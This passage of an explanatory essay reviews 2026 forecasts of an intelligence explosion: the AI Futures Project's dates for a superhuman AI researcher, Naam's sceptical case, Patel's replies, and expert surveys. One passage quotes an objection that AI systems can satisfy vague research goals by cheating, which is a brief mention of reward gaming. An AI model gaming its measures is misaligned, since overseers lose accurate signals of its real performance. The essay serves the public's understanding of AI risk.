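The AI Futures Project had been much more surprised. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 below 4%. The group defines a superhuman AI researcher as, roughly, AI good enough that a company would do better with it alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo had put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%. All the group's forecasters now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless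 companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They used several methods:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rising productivity gain from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
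| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but this is less reassuring than it looks because most of the methods rely on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's data, and an error in either would move several dates together. The last method is especially doubtful because its model gave the observation a probability below 4%. The model may therefore be wrong, and discarding every run that disagrees with the observation doesn't fix it. Lifland and colleagues discuss why the model may have failed but reach no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the model gave later dates.

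Progress was behind the scenario in July, but AI's contribution to research was ahead of it in November. The July comparison combines benchmarks, revenue and other measures, while the November one covers only how much AI helps with research. In February, that contribution was among the quantities behind schedule, so much of the change is new information about one company, obtained in one investigation. The forecast could move back just as quickly.

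### Naam's case against an explosion

In September, before METR's assessment appeared, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) made the year's most detailed sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away.

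By the logic of Yudkowsky's reactor, each improvement in such a weak loop would lead to a smaller one. If each is a fifth as large as the one before, the total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1.25 times the original improvement. If each is a tenth as large, the total is 1.11 times the original. AI would then add 11% to 25% to the progress that people and computing power were already producing, a useful gain but far from an explosion.

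Naam argues that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research is weak. He says real research is harder than benchmarks, which is why systems that are already superhuman at narrow tasks haven't transformed it. He also says that AI use can be impressively high while its returns diminish sharply. If a company merges eight times as much code but its models improve only twice as fast, most of the extra code has gone into overcoming the difficulty of the problem or into work of little value. He uses OpenAI's own data to argue that the loop is weak at that company.

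Naam also argues that AI companies have kept up their pace by using exponentially more computing power, money and people. Since ideas get harder to find, a company might need better AI just to keep progress steady. Cotra makes the same point when she says that productivity must keep rising to hold the new pace, but she and Naam disagree about whether AI is improving quickly enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

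METR's findings are a serious problem for Naam's claim that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, at least if "runaway" includes any large increase in speed. They weaken his main conclusion less, because a company can double its speed once, through better tools, without having a loop that sustains itself. However, it is uncertain how far the loop falls short. Cunningham and colleagues compare a 9% gain per index point with a threshold of 15%, which puts the loop within a factor of two of sustaining itself, and their figures may already be out of date. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the debate needs better data.

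Other sceptics question whether AI research is as well suited to automation as defenders of the premise believe. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, quotes Cindy Wu's objection that much of the difficulty in AI research is turning a vague goal into something measurable that a system can't satisfy by cheating, and producing the data to go with it. An AI that is good at raising scores doesn't solve that problem.

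Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that researchers already have good measures. They can test how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Methods that work on one measure often work on others. For example, the transformer was invented for translation but also turned out to be good at generating text and images. On data, he cites a study he commissioned that compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs, and most of the improvement came from filtering and from artificially generated text, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other fields.

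Patel's reply is persuasive about pretraining, where prediction error gives a clear score, but less persuasive about the abilities that current models lack. He says himself that AI is still worse than people at almost everything in the economy, and that a system able to solve famous mathematical problems can't edit his videos. His forecast depends on rapid progress in measurable research producing a system that learns as generally as people do. This could happen, but the AECI, which also consists of measurable tasks, can't confirm it.

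In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economist Noah Smith writes that he has become sceptical of making an intelligence explosion the centre of the debate about AI safety. When he introduced Naam's article, he had argued that AI would probably be strongly superhuman at most things soon, with or without an explosion. But the speed still matters to anyone who has to prepare, since a government that could adapt to a change over fifteen years might fail to adapt to the same change over two.

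### What researchers expect

Expert opinion has shifted less than the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In a 2016 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences what would happen once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of that point, and a 20% chance of an explosive improvement in global technology. Most of these researchers evidently thought a rapid explosion was possible but unlikely. They answered before modern language models existed, so their views are mainly of historical interest.

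By 2025, the idea was much more familiar to the people building AI. For a study published in March 2026, Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The group generally agreed that recursive self-improvement was possible but disagreed about when it would happen, and academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than company researchers. Company researchers have better information because they see unreleased systems, but they have also chosen to work at places where people take the idea seriously. A sample of 25 is too small to represent the field.

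The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates than the AI Futures Project. Its panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction.

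Part of the gap arises because the forecasts answer different questions. AI could replace AI researchers long before it could outperform the best lawyers, teachers and managers, and it might replace a mathematician before it replaces Patel's video editor. But the AI Futures Project also sees a substantial chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, so the forecasts still differ by about twenty years on the same question. The Institute's panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's work inside Anthropic.
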